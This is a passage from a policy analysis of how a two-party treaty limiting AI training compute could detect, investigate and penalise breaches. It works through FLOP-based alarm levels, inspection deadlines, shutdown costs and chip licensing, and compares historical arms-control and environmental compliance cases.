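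The IAEA already bases its detection deadlines on what a violator could achieve. It aims to detect any diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly enough for a bomb, within one month, and it reminded Iran of this goal in July 2025 (IAEA, 2026). For A and B, a reasonable alarm level would be 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the training limit. The level has to be well below the limit because a run may already have been under way when inspectors lost access.

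| H100s at the site | Possible in three weeks | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 × 10^23 FLOP | about 290 days |
| 10,000 | 7 × 10^24 FLOP | about 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | about 3 days |

The draft clause on material breach looks crude beside these figures, because its limit of ten days is the same for a tiny site as for a huge one. A better version of item (c) would be:

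> (c) keeps inspectors out of one or more sites after the deadline for admitting them, if those sites could have performed 10^25 FLOP during all such delays in the past year, and the party also
>
> (i) refuses the forms of alternative access listed in the annex; or
>
> (ii) fails to preserve the records that would show what the sites did.

The annex could list visits with sensitive equipment covered, power readings from outside the building, sealed copies of logs, and meetings at another location. Agreeing on the list in advance would give the two states less to argue about while inspectors were being refused entry.

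The same conditions work for missing reports. One missing report from a site with 100,000 H100s passes the alarm level, and the breach becomes core once A also withholds or loses the site's records. At a site with 1,000 chips, A would have to omit about ten monthly reports to reach the same level.

B may want the inspection because it doubts A's chip count, so it should instead estimate the site's capacity from its electricity supply, which is harder to hide.

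B could also abuse the test by demanding entry to A's most secret sites, hoping A will refuse. North Korea made a similar complaint in 1993, when it accused IAEA officials of joining a plot against it. The annex gives A some protection, because B gains no right to end the treaty if A accepts a listed alternative and keeps its records. The treaty could also require B to state its grounds. The IAEA, for example, already had contradictory samples from its own inspections before it relied on satellite pictures. An innocent party can also benefit from allowing a visit. In September 1992, a visit was enough to clear one of the two suspected North Korean sites.

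A more troubling objection is that a harsh finding may lead a state to cut off the access inspectors still have. North Korea announced its withdrawal 15 days after the Board demanded entry, and Iran reportedly announced a new enrichment plant after the vote in June 2025. Either government might have acted anyway, and North Korea also cited American military exercises. Still, the risk is a good reason to give B the right, but not the duty, to suspend or end the treaty after a core breach.

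### Three weeks at A's gate

Suppose the site where A kept inspectors out for three weeks holds 100,000 H100s. It could have reached the alarm level of 10^25 FLOP by the third day. Including the five days A had to admit the inspectors, the site went uninspected for 26 days after B's request. A forbidden 29-day run that began three days before the request would have ended just as the inspectors got in.

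Because this site is large enough on its own, it doesn't matter that this was A's first refusal or that B could still visit 99 other sites. The remaining questions are whether A refused the alternatives and whether it kept its records.

In one version, A reports a coolant leak on the first day and sends photographs. It lets B's inspectors read the power meter and seal a copy of the logs, and it opens the undamaged halls after a week. A has broken its duty to admit the inspectors to the whole site on time, but B can still work out what the chips were doing, so on this test the breach is procedural, not core.

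In the other version, A says that the site is secret and refuses everything on the list, which makes the breach core. Evidence may also have been lost during the delay, even if nobody set out to delete it. Baker and colleagues suggest that, to protect privacy, companies might store the data from people's use of AI models for only a few days when checks find no discrepancies, so that data could be gone after three weeks. Companies have practical reasons to keep training data for longer, but a company hiding a forbidden run would have a stronger reason to delete it. The treaty should therefore require A to preserve all records from the moment B requests an inspection.

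B could now give notice that it will suspend or end the treaty, on the ground that A blocked a check the treaty can't work without, but it could not claim to have proved a forbidden run. If A opens the gate in the fourth week and its records are complete and show nothing forbidden, the refusal was still a core breach, though B has much less reason to use its right to leave.

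## Clarification, correction and closer inspection

B will usually notice a discrepancy before it knows whether A has breached the agreement. Suppose one of A's sites used more electricity in March than its declared jobs explain. The cause could be a faulty meter, a job that somebody forgot to declare or a forbidden training run. B can take several steps to find the cause before it suspends anything, and some of those steps also correct the fault.

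### Six steps short of suspension

Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in rising order of severity: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive verification, a precautionary pause and a partial penalty. They leave out a corrected declaration, which is all that most mistaken reports need. For A and B, the full sequence could work like this:

| Step | What it costs | What it repairs | What allows the next step |
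|---|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | A little official time | A misunderstanding | No answer in time, or one that leaves the discrepancy unexplained |
| Corrected declaration | Staff time and some embarrassment | A false or missing entry | No correction in time, or one that conflicts with other evidence |
| Focused investigation | Inspectors' time and disruption at the site | B's ignorance about that site | A specific question that ordinary methods can't answer |
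| More intrusive checks | Some of A's secrets | The same ignorance, where ordinary methods fail | A refusal, or signs of a run still in progress |
| Precautionary shutdown | About $5 million a day for 100,000 H100s | Nothing, but it stops further computation | An inquiry that ends without clearing A |
| Partial penalty | Depends on the penalty | Some of B's loss | A core breach, or repetition |

The last column is a proposal, because Baker and colleagues say little about when to move from one step to another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its open questions include how to design an "escalation ladder" and what a more expensive but more reliable second check would look like after a first monitor raises an alarm.

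The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* has clearer triggers. A state that finds an answer inadequate can ask the treaty's executive council to get a further answer, and the council can have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the state is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the council. It can ask for a special session of all the parties after 60 days without a resolution, or sooner if the matter is urgent.

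The state may also request a challenge inspection at any point, without going through the other stages. A and B should copy that rule. If B had to finish each stage before it could inspect, A could use the early stages to delay the inspection.

### Questions and corrections

Requesting clarification takes so little effort that B can do it over any discrepancy. The request's value depends on what A must include in its answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the answer to give enough information to settle the doubt and to explain how that information settles it. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires only "clarification", a requirement that a letter denying everything might satisfy.

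A public question can also do harm. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, argue that states find it easier to build confidence behind the scenes than to resolve concerns in public, where a rival can use a formal request to score political points. Under the test-ban treaty, which is not in force, one state can question another directly without telling anyone else. The Scher draft requires the complaining state to inform the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time as the other party. A and B would do better to let their experts raise small matters privately, as long as B can start the formal process and its deadlines at any time.

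The time allowed for a correction should depend on the number of chips involved. The alarm level for blocked inspections, 10^25 FLOP, works here too. It would take 2,000 missing H100s about 145 days to reach it, and 20,000 about 14 days. The treaty could allow 30 days, or less if the missing chips could reach the alarm level sooner. A would then have the full 30 days for any error of up to about 9,600 chips. (The Scher draft requires an updated chip register only every 90 days, so an error that nobody questioned could stand for three months.)

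If A adds 20,000 chips to its list, B still doesn't know how they were used beforehand, so A must supply their past records along with the corrected number. A should also have a reason to find its own mistakes. For example, the agreement could exclude small errors that A corrects unprompted from the totals that lead to an investigation, but count those A corrects only after B asks.

### Closer checks

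In a focused investigation, inspectors apply their usual methods more intensively to one site, company or group of staff. Baker and colleagues suggest drawing larger random samples of chips, jobs or interviewees, and assigning more analysts or satellites. They compare this with the IAEA's practice of recounting all the nuclear material at a facility, which is slow and expensive. The expense encourages the inspected party to keep better records, because sloppy ones bring the inspectors back.

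Rerunning a larger sample of jobs can make detection much more likely. Suppose a site logs 1,000 jobs in a month, and five of them are parts of a forbidden run under false names. Inspectors who rerun 20 jobs at random have about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the five. If they rerun 300, the chance rises to about 83%, for 15 times the work. Inspectors could do that much work every month at one site, but not at all 100 of A's sites.

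Investigating before imposing a penalty also makes it less likely that a compliant party is punished. In the repeated game between A and B, an alarm went off in 5% of the months when A complied and 60% of the months when A cheated. Suppose B now investigates every alarm before responding, and the investigation confirms 80% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. B would then punish a compliant A in 0.5% of months and a cheating A in 48%. Under permanent termination, the value of complying rises from 10.3 to 18.3, and the largest extra gain that the threat deters rises from 5.4 to 8.2. The threat deters more even though B catches cheating less often, because a compliant A has much more to lose. This result assumes that investigating is quick and free, and that the alarm and the investigation fail independently. If both relied on the same wrong estimate of chip speed, the investigation would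 mostly repeat the alarm's mistake.

More intrusive checks reveal more of A's confidential information, and A can't make it secret again. The least revealing check is a test of A's computing from which B learns only whether the site complied. Baker and colleagues warn that an output of even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or some training data. They would therefore let more people examine A's declarations in stages, beginning with A's own employees. In the most revealing check, B's inspectors would read A's code themselves, which gives up confidentiality altogether. Before each increase in access, B should have to state the question it can't answer without it.

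The Scher draft also sets terms for challenge inspections. If the Executive Council agrees by consensus to an inspection, the host state has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and inspect the people and vehicles that leave it. No party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. At that limit, a state with 100 data centres could expect each site to be inspected about once every five years if the inspectors spread their visits evenly.

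### Deadlines and the speed of training

Article XI of the Scher draft deals with disputes. A state with a concern notifies the other party, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If that fails, the complaining state can turn to the Executive Council, which may share what it knows, order further documents, hold closed technical sessions or consider a challenge inspection. The draft sets no deadline for the council's decision.

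The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a clarification, while the test-ban treaty requires a state to reply within 48 hours. Scher and colleagues halved the ten-day limit to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they accept that five days may still be too long. They hope the process is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before taking "protective actions", which in their draft can include sabotage and military strikes.

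At the rate used so far, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a site with 100,000 H100s completes 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days and 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the Scher draft, in about seven hours. The deadlines therefore mean very different things under the two limits:

| Period | Share of one run at the A–B limit | Runs possible at the Scher limit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (access, Scher draft) | 3.5% | 3 |
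| 36 hours (acknowledgement, Scher draft) | 5% | 5 |
| 48 hours (reply, test-ban treaty) | 7% | 6 |
| 5 days (clarification, Scher draft) | 17% | 17 |
| 10 days (clarification, chemical weapons) | 35% | 34 |
| 60 days (special session, chemical weapons) | 207% | 207 |

Five days to acknowledge a question is tolerable under the A–B limit if B asks early, but under the Scher limit a site of this size could finish five forbidden runs in that time. A site would need at least about 5,800 H100s to finish one such run in five days.

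These figures may be too generous. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, using lower-precision arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. That is about 10^15 useful operations per second per chip, two and a half times the rate assumed here. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would finish a run at the Scher limit in under three hours and one at the A–B limit in about 12 days, so a ten-day deadline would cover most of a forbidden run even under the looser treaty. A and B should agree on a conversion rate in advance, or they will argue about it during the inquiry.

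The Scher draft depends less on its deadlines than it appears to in the table. Inspectors would continuously verify chip use at declared sites, and if they could no longer rule out forbidden work, Article VII would require the operator to switch the chips off. The five-day deadline matters more where there is no monitoring, such as at a suspected secret cluster, which must be found before it can be shut down.

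### Shutdowns during an inquiry

Inspectors have to stop the chips before asking questions if a large site can reach the limit in seven hours, but B can usually ask first if reaching it takes 29 days. Under the Scher draft, a shutdown is the ordinary response to a gap in verification, which makes sense for the seven-hour limit. Baker and colleagues treat a shutdown as an emergency measure for extreme cases, which makes sense for the 29-day limit.

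For A and B, a reasonable rule would allow a shutdown only if the site could pass 10^25 FLOP before A's answer is due, counting from the last time B could account for its work. A site with 10,000 H100s takes 29 days to reach that level, so it could keep running through a five-day inquiry. A site with 100,000 takes about three days and would have to stop. A could avoid that by answering within 48 hours, when the site would have reached only about 7% of the training limit, provided B's records were complete up to the day it asked. (At the faster rate, the site would pass the alarm level in about 28 hours, and even 48 hours would be too long.)

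Baker and colleagues assume in one calculation that an H100 rents for $2 an hour. At that price, 100,000 idle chips cost about $4.8 million a day, or $24 million for five days, before counting the customers who lose service. That is too much to impose over a late report. B fears a much larger loss from a forbidden run, and A bears the cost of a shutdown, so B has a motive to ask for shutdowns too readily. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the council considers whether a state that abuses the right to a challenge inspection should pay part of the inspection's cost. A and B could go further and have B pay half the cost of any shutdown that ends with A cleared.

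A less disruptive option may be to slow the connections between chips. Training with 2025 algorithms requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, according to Scher and colleagues. A site with slow connections could therefore keep serving its customers but not carry out a large training run. New training methods could weaken this measure, which is one reason Scher and colleagues' draft bans research into some of them.

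A shutdown does not undo a violation. If A was training a forbidden model, A can resume training from the last saved copy once the power returns. Switching off chips also erases their working memory, so inspectors should secure the logs and saved copies beforehand.

If an inquiry leaves doubts, the other party may still want a partial penalty, and the best partial penalties also reduce those doubts. After a finding of violation, the Scher draft lets the council require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, and call for sanctions. Extra monitoring suits a series of late reports, and giving up chips suits a hidden cluster.

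### Iran's excess heavy water in 2016

Iran twice exceeded a limit slightly and corrected the excess without any suspension. The 2015 nuclear deal capped its stock of heavy water, which certain reactors need in order to run, at 130 tonnes. Two IAEA reports from 2016, in February and December, give the figures:

| | February | November |
|---|---|---|
| Stock when inspectors found the excess | 130.9 tonnes | 130.1 tonnes |
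| Excess as a share of the limit | 0.7% | 0.08% |
| Amount Iran shipped out | 20 tonnes | 11 tonnes |
| Time from finding to shipment | Up to 7 days | 11 days |

Iran's heavy-water plant could make about 16 tonnes a year, so the February excess was about three weeks' output and the November one about two days'. Inspectors had already sealed the 20 tonnes for shipment when they measured the February excess. On 25 October, the IAEA found the stock at exactly 130.0 tonnes. Its Director General, Yukiya Amano, raised the matter with the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a week later, but the stock still went over the limit. Iran then offered to ship out five tonnes, and three days later added another six.

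The IAEA responded to the second excess with a warning. JURIST's *IAEA* (2016), a legal news report, quotes Amano as saying such situations "should be avoided in future in order to maintain international confidence". Inspectors checked the 11 tonnes at their destination on 6 December, four weeks after finding the excess.

Critics thought this was too lenient. *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran's Heavy Water* (2016), a policy brief from FDD, a Washington research institute, pointed out that the IAEA had reported the February shipment before verifying how much had left. The complaint is fair as to the IAEA's wording, but inspectors had measured and sealed the 20 tonnes before they were shipped.

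The more serious dispute was about what the limit covered. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* counted the 11 tonnes of heavy water stored abroad as still Iran's, which put its stock at 135.2 tonnes. On that reading, shipping the water out had not corrected the breach. The broadcaster SBS had described the limit as apparently "soft", and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran* explains that it came from an assessment of Iran's needs. A compute agreement could face the same problem if A moved undeclared chips to a third country and kept using them remotely. The treaty should therefore specify whether a duty depends on the chips' location, owner or user.

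The case also shows a flaw in the draft clause for A and B, which makes a second run above the limit within two years a material breach, however small the excess. Under a similar rule, Iran's second excess, which amounted to two days' output, would have entitled the other parties to end the deal. But the clause can't be as lenient as the parties were in 2016, because A can't give up what it learned from a training run the way Iran could ship out its excess. A sensible change would be to ignore a second overrun of less than 5%, about the margin of error in B's estimates, if A reports it before B asks. A could exploit that by routinely training 4% over the limit, so a third overrun should count as a material breach whatever its size.

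### Who should inspect

Every step so far assumes that B's own officials do the checking. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, tests that assumption against a Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used inspectors from an institution 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more parties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time.

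A and B would therefore be following common practice if they inspected each other. The Scher draft combines the two models. It has a technical body for the whole coalition, and separate American and Chinese verification efforts receive everything that body learns.

Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that report continuously, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the other party. A compute limit that a large site can reach in seven hours calls for continuous monitoring. But two states can monitor continuously without an institution. For 13 years under a 1987 missile treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

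All ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with satellites and other national means of surveillance come from two-party treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty with more parties should include such protection, and the Scher draft does.

One proposal is for unusual compute readings to trigger inspections automatically, because states have avoided accusing violators with powerful patrons. Automatic triggers would spare B a diplomatic quarrel but would produce many inquiries. If each of A's 100 sites had a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, there would be about 60 false alarms a year. If every alarm led to a challenge inspection, the 20 that the Scher draft allows would run out in four months. Requests for clarification and focused investigations would have to resolve at least two-thirds of the alarms first.

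The findings come from a blog post written after a two-day research event. They show which designs states chose, but not which caught more cheating. According to the post, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that can't hire people who understand the logs will have trouble with every step after the first.

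### Managing breaches or deterring them

Scholars of treaties have long disagreed about whether clarification and correction are usually enough. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states generally mean to keep their agreements. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, following a settled rule saves them from reconsidering each decision, and officials feel bound by what their state has signed. They attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time a government needs to make changes at home. Because sanctions are costly and states rarely use them, they recommended managing breaches through reporting, consultation, technical help and persuasion.

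Several of the cases fit this account. Observers of the Iran deal disagreed about what the heavy-water limit covered, and Egypt's atomic energy authority lacked full control over the country's nuclear material. A's reports could be late because its office is understaffed, in which case B could help more by sending software than by threatening to leave the agreement.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high and enforcement rare, but thought this was mainly because states sign agreements that require little of them. They measured the "depth" of an agreement by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. A deeper agreement gives each party more to gain by cheating, so it needs a heavier penalty to deter cheating. Management may be enough for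 shallow agreements, but on their account it can't replace enforcement for more demanding ones.

The repeated game with false alarms gives the same result. Longer suspensions were needed to deter cheating when the gains from it were larger, and even termination didn't deter it when the gains were largest. Better clarification can reduce false alarms, but it doesn't make a forbidden model less valuable to A.

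A treaty's depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty. That makes the theory easy to fit to events afterwards. Iran's heavy-water corrections could show that management works, or that Iran gained too little from a two-day excess to risk the deal's benefits. The causes of non-compliance that Chayes and Chayes list aren't always innocent. A state decides how many people work in its reporting office, and it may prefer a vague clause that it hopes to exploit.

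On balance, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom have the better argument about training limits. The Scher draft would forbid states to train models comparable to some already in public use, which is a very deep commitment, and it provides for sanctions and force. An agreement that required only reports would be a much smaller commitment for a state that already meters its chips, and management could probably handle most breaches. But a treaty with both duties can't leave missing reports to management and reserve enforcement for the training limit, because a missing report from a large site can hide a forbidden training run.

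In *Paths to Compliance*, Jonas Tallberg (2002) found that the two approaches worked best together in the European Union. The European Commission negotiates with a government first and takes it to court if that fails, and most cases end before judgment. A and B have no such court. A would answer B's questions within five days partly because it wants the treaty to work and partly because B may take action if it doesn't.

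## Suspension and automatic penalties

If A doesn't answer B's questions or refuses to let inspectors in, B can suspend part of the treaty before it considers ending it. Inspections continue under some suspensions but not others.

### Benefits, matching duties and the whole agreement

B could withdraw a benefit A gets from the agreement, such as a vote on a joint committee, chip supplies or market access. It could stop performing its matching duties, for example by refusing A's inspectors for as long as A refuses B's. Or it could suspend the whole treaty, so that neither side has to report, admit inspectors or keep to the limit.

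| What B suspends | B's inspections of A | A's inspections of B | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's benefits | Continue | Continue | Stays |
| B's matching duties | A still owes them, but may stop | Stop | Stays |
| The whole treaty | Stop | Stop | Lapses for the time being |

Only withdrawing benefits keeps inspections running on both sides. B needs inspections most during a suspension, when it has to find out whether A has repaired the breach. If the alarm was false, an inspection is the quickest way to show it. In the repeated game, B also lost out from every false alarm, and withdrawing a benefit shifts most of that loss to A.

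A might still expel the inspectors in retaliation, but that would be a new core breach. If B had already turned A's inspectors away, A could claim that it was only doing the same.

Under the A–B treaty as it stands, each side gets only the other's reports, access and restraint, so B can penalize A only by suspending its own duties. Negotiators who want a milder option have to add a benefit that a party can later lose. B could promise to license the sale of a fixed number of chips to A each year, and A could promise to supply a mineral that B's chip factories need. Without such a promise, B could still stop selling chips at any time, but A would have less to gain from complying.

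### Greece's emissions accounts

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries and let them trade emission rights. To trade, a country needed a reliable system for counting its emissions. When reviewers examined Greece's system in 2007, Greece was moving the work from a contractor to its environment ministry. The reviewers could not meet the staff who were taking over, according to the *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2008) from the UN's climate change body, the UNFCCC. By early 2008, Greece had handed part of the work to another contractor. It also submitted its emissions inventory for 2005 more than seven months late.

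The Protocol's enforcement branch, a standing panel of elected members, took up the case based on the reviewers' report. On 17 April 2008 it declared Greece in non-compliance and barred it from emissions trading. This was the first such ruling since the Protocol took effect in 2005, according to The Irish Times' *Greece suspended from carbon trading*. Greece had three months to produce a plan for keeping its system working through staff changes, and also had to prepare for a review visit. In October the branch asked for a revised plan. The visit went well, and the UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) restored Greece's eligibility on 13 November, after 210 days.

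Greece's breach was procedural, and the ruling did not find that it had emitted too much. The penalty suspended Greece from trading emission rights, the one activity that made no sense without reliable accounts, since a country that can't count its emissions can't know how many rights it has to spare. The suspension also led to more inspection, because Greece could not trade again until reviewers had visited. For A and B, the closest equivalent would be to stop chip deliveries while A's chip register is unreliable.

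Luxembourg, by contrast, was almost three years late with another required report, and the UNFCCC committee only noted this "with increasing concern". The enforcement branch could act only on duties closely tied to the emissions target, such as the accounts. A compute treaty could similarly reserve automatic penalties for failures that affect the count of chips or operations, and use reminders for the rest.

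The branch also opened a case against Canada in 2008 and dropped it that June after a hearing, before Canada had lost anything. In the Greek case, this careful process took 108 days from the reviewers' question to the penalty, which would be far too slow for a large data centre. It is also unclear how much the penalty achieved, because Greece had reported significant progress to the branch before the ban began.

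### Syria's votes

Syria lost political rights rather than commercial ones for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined the convention in 2013 and declared an arsenal, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine. According to Diplomat Magazine, the council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) asked Syria in July 2020 to correct its declarations, and Syria missed the deadline. In April 2021 the member states suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the council and hold office. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) notes that Syria was the first member to lose its rights since the OPCW began in 1997.

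The OPCW cannot expel a member, according to Syria Direct, so Syria remained bound by every duty in the Convention. In a statement published by the OPCW (2021), the 46 states behind the proposal called the breach a violation of the Convention's "very core" but stressed that Syria could still speak at meetings.

The suspension did little to change the behaviour of Bashar al-Assad's government, which had used nerve gas on civilians and was unlikely to give up its remaining stock to regain its vote. For much of the next two years, Syria refused a visa to one of the OPCW's technical experts, which held up talks on its declarations.

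Syria began cooperating after Assad fell in December 2024. OPCW inspectors began visiting sites in February 2025, and by May 2026 they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets at places that Assad's government had never declared, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, just over five years after they were suspended. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete a list of measures first, and the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) repeats that condition. But the council apparently acted before Syria had completed them all, since TASS's *OPCW reinstates Syria’s rights under Chemical Weapons Convention* describes it as welcoming progress on "remaining issues". The OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances", according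 to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

That flexibility was sensible because the new government was opening the sites that the old one had hidden. Inspectors needed no new treaty when they returned, since Syria had never left the Convention. The light penalty preserved the legal basis for inspections until a more willing government took over, though it did not force the old government to comply.

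### Matching restrictions under Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 km, saying that a long, winding Polish flight had disrupted civil air traffic. The United States considered the limit a violation. From January 2018 it restricted Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 km and stopped Russian crews from staying overnight at two American air bases. It said it would lift these measures once Russia complied.

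Russia kept its limit for two more years. In February 2020 it allowed the United States, Estonia and Lithuania a slightly longer flight over Kaliningrad, but it is unclear whether the American restrictions influenced that decision. By then the United States was considering leaving the treaty, which it did that November.

The American response was small, reversible and in the same field as the Russian limit, which made it easy to defend as proportionate. It also left most flights untouched, but it reduced observation further. Matching restrictions do more harm to the side that depends more on inspections, which may be the side that complied. If B's companies publish the size and location of their data centres and A's do not, B loses far more than A when both sides restrict visits.

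### New START without inspectors

Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023 after a dispute over inspections. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for up to 18 inspections a year, a data exchange every six months and regular notifications. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to resume them, arguing that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. The United States found Russia in non-compliance in January 2023, and President Putin announced the suspension the following month.

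New START has no clause that allows suspension, and the United States called Russia's announcement legally invalid. It still responded in kind by withholding its own data that spring, and in June it stopped most notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, and they continued to notify each other of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

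The limits therefore remained for three years without the treaty's checks, until the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Each side could still watch the other's silos, bombers and submarines from space, but satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile. In its report on 2024, the US State Department could not confirm that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit, and thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year.

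Washington had a fair reason for withholding its data, because continuing to send it would have rewarded Russia for sending nothing. But withholding it did not bring inspections back. The war in Ukraine probably explains that better than any detail of the American measures, but the case does not support the idea that matching a refusal will end it quickly.

Such an arrangement would work less well in an AI treaty. A state that wants many more missiles needs years to build them, and satellites can follow much of the work. A forbidden training run can take far less time, and the building looks the same from above whatever the chips are doing. If a suspension clause kept the limit but stopped inspections, B would have little evidence of A's compliance beyond A's own assurances.

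### Vetoes over findings

None of the penalties on Greece or Syria required the accused state's consent. If the OPCW cannot reach consensus, it decides by a two-thirds majority of the states voting. Eighty-seven states voted to suspend Syria's rights, according to FDD's *OPCW Member States Hold Syria Accountable for Chemical Weapons Use* (2021). CCTV+'s *Netherlands-Syria/Chemical Weapons* (2021) reports that China, Russia and 13 others voted against. In the UN Security Council, either China or Russia could have vetoed the decision.

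Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that begins with only the United States and China and takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. The council also decides whether a party has violated the agreement and what should follow. The draft does not require an accused member to abstain, so it seems that the United States and China, the two parties with the most chips, could each block a finding against themselves and avoid the penalties that every other party could face.

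The United States and China would probably each refuse to join a body that might condemn them without their consent. A veto also matters less between two powers that can each act alone, as the draft allows. But it lets either country block a shared finding that other countries could follow. If China blocked a finding that it had cheated, the United States would have to persuade each chip-making country separately, and China could call the evidence invented.

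Two other provisions of the draft partly avoid the veto. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either country can halt the other's projects by withholding a signature, without proving a violation. This penalty is quick, but the other country could respond in the same way, and a quarrel could stop all such projects in both countries. The head of the draft's technical body can also change the compute thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues do not extend this power to penalties. If they did, a suspension could start quickly, but an accused council member could still veto its approval and the suspension would end after 30 days.

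### The snapback against Iran

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran found a way to prevent a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any state still in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so bring the sanctions back.

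France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave this notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the 15 votes. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

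Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European states had not properly used the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their promises by keeping sanctions due to end in 2023. The Europeans replied that they had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. On 18 October, Iran, Russia and China declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. Some states therefore treat the sanctions as binding law and others treat them as void.

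The United States had already tried to give notice in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, arguing that the resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. A clause that lets one state start a penalty needs to specify whether a state that has left the agreement, or is itself in breach, can still use it.

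The snapback also could not be applied in part. Notice brought back all the sanctions in six earlier resolutions, including an arms embargo, asset freezes and a ban on enriching uranium, so the Europeans could not respond to a blocked camera by restoring only the arms embargo. Iran had stated in the deal that it would treat any return of sanctions as a reason to stop performing its own commitments, so using the snapback was closer to ending the deal than to suspending part of it.

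The severity of the penalty may help explain why the Europeans waited so long to give notice, though they also hoped for a new agreement. Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, far above the deal's limit of 3.67%. The Europeans gave notice more than four years later, seven weeks before their right to do so was due to expire. After the sanctions returned, Iran abandoned an arrangement for renewed inspections that it had reached with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September.

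The United States and China could not simply copy the design for an agreement between themselves. In 2015, Russia and China gave up their veto over penalties on Iran, but in a compute agreement each country would be giving up its protection against penalties on itself. They might accept a reversed veto for a small penalty, such as a delay in chip deliveries, but probably not for penalties as heavy as those on Iran.

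### Chips that stop without a licence

A could finish a forbidden run at its largest site even within the snapback's 30 days. Some researchers propose building a faster penalty into the chips. Under "offline licensing", each chip counts its own work and stops when its licence runs out, unless the owner loads a new one with a valid digital signature. The chip needs no internet connection. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which three include offline licensing and four include kill switches, which disable chips on command.

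A licence could suspend A's use of its chips while leaving every inspection duty in place, and it would work even after A had expelled the inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten regard cutting the power to a monitored building as a reliable last resort, but this requires someone with access to the switch.

Choosing how long a licence should last is hard because a long one lets A finish a forbidden run after B has stopped signing, while a short one creates more chances for a compliant site to be shut down by mistake. The figures below assume that A has 100 sites, that one renewal in 1,000 fails by error, and that the site B worries about holds 100,000 H100s.

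| Length of licence | Share of a forbidden run still possible after the last renewal | Renewals a year | Accidental shutdowns a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5% | 36,500 | 37 |
| 3 days | 10% | 12,200 | 12 |
| 7 days | 24% | 5,200 | 5 |
| 30 days | 104% | 1,200 | 1 |

Overlapping licences would prevent most accidental stops. If B signs a new three-day licence every day, a site stops only after three failures in a row, which at this error rate would almost never happen by chance. A fire or cyberattack that kept the signing office from issuing licences for three days would still stop all 100 sites at once.

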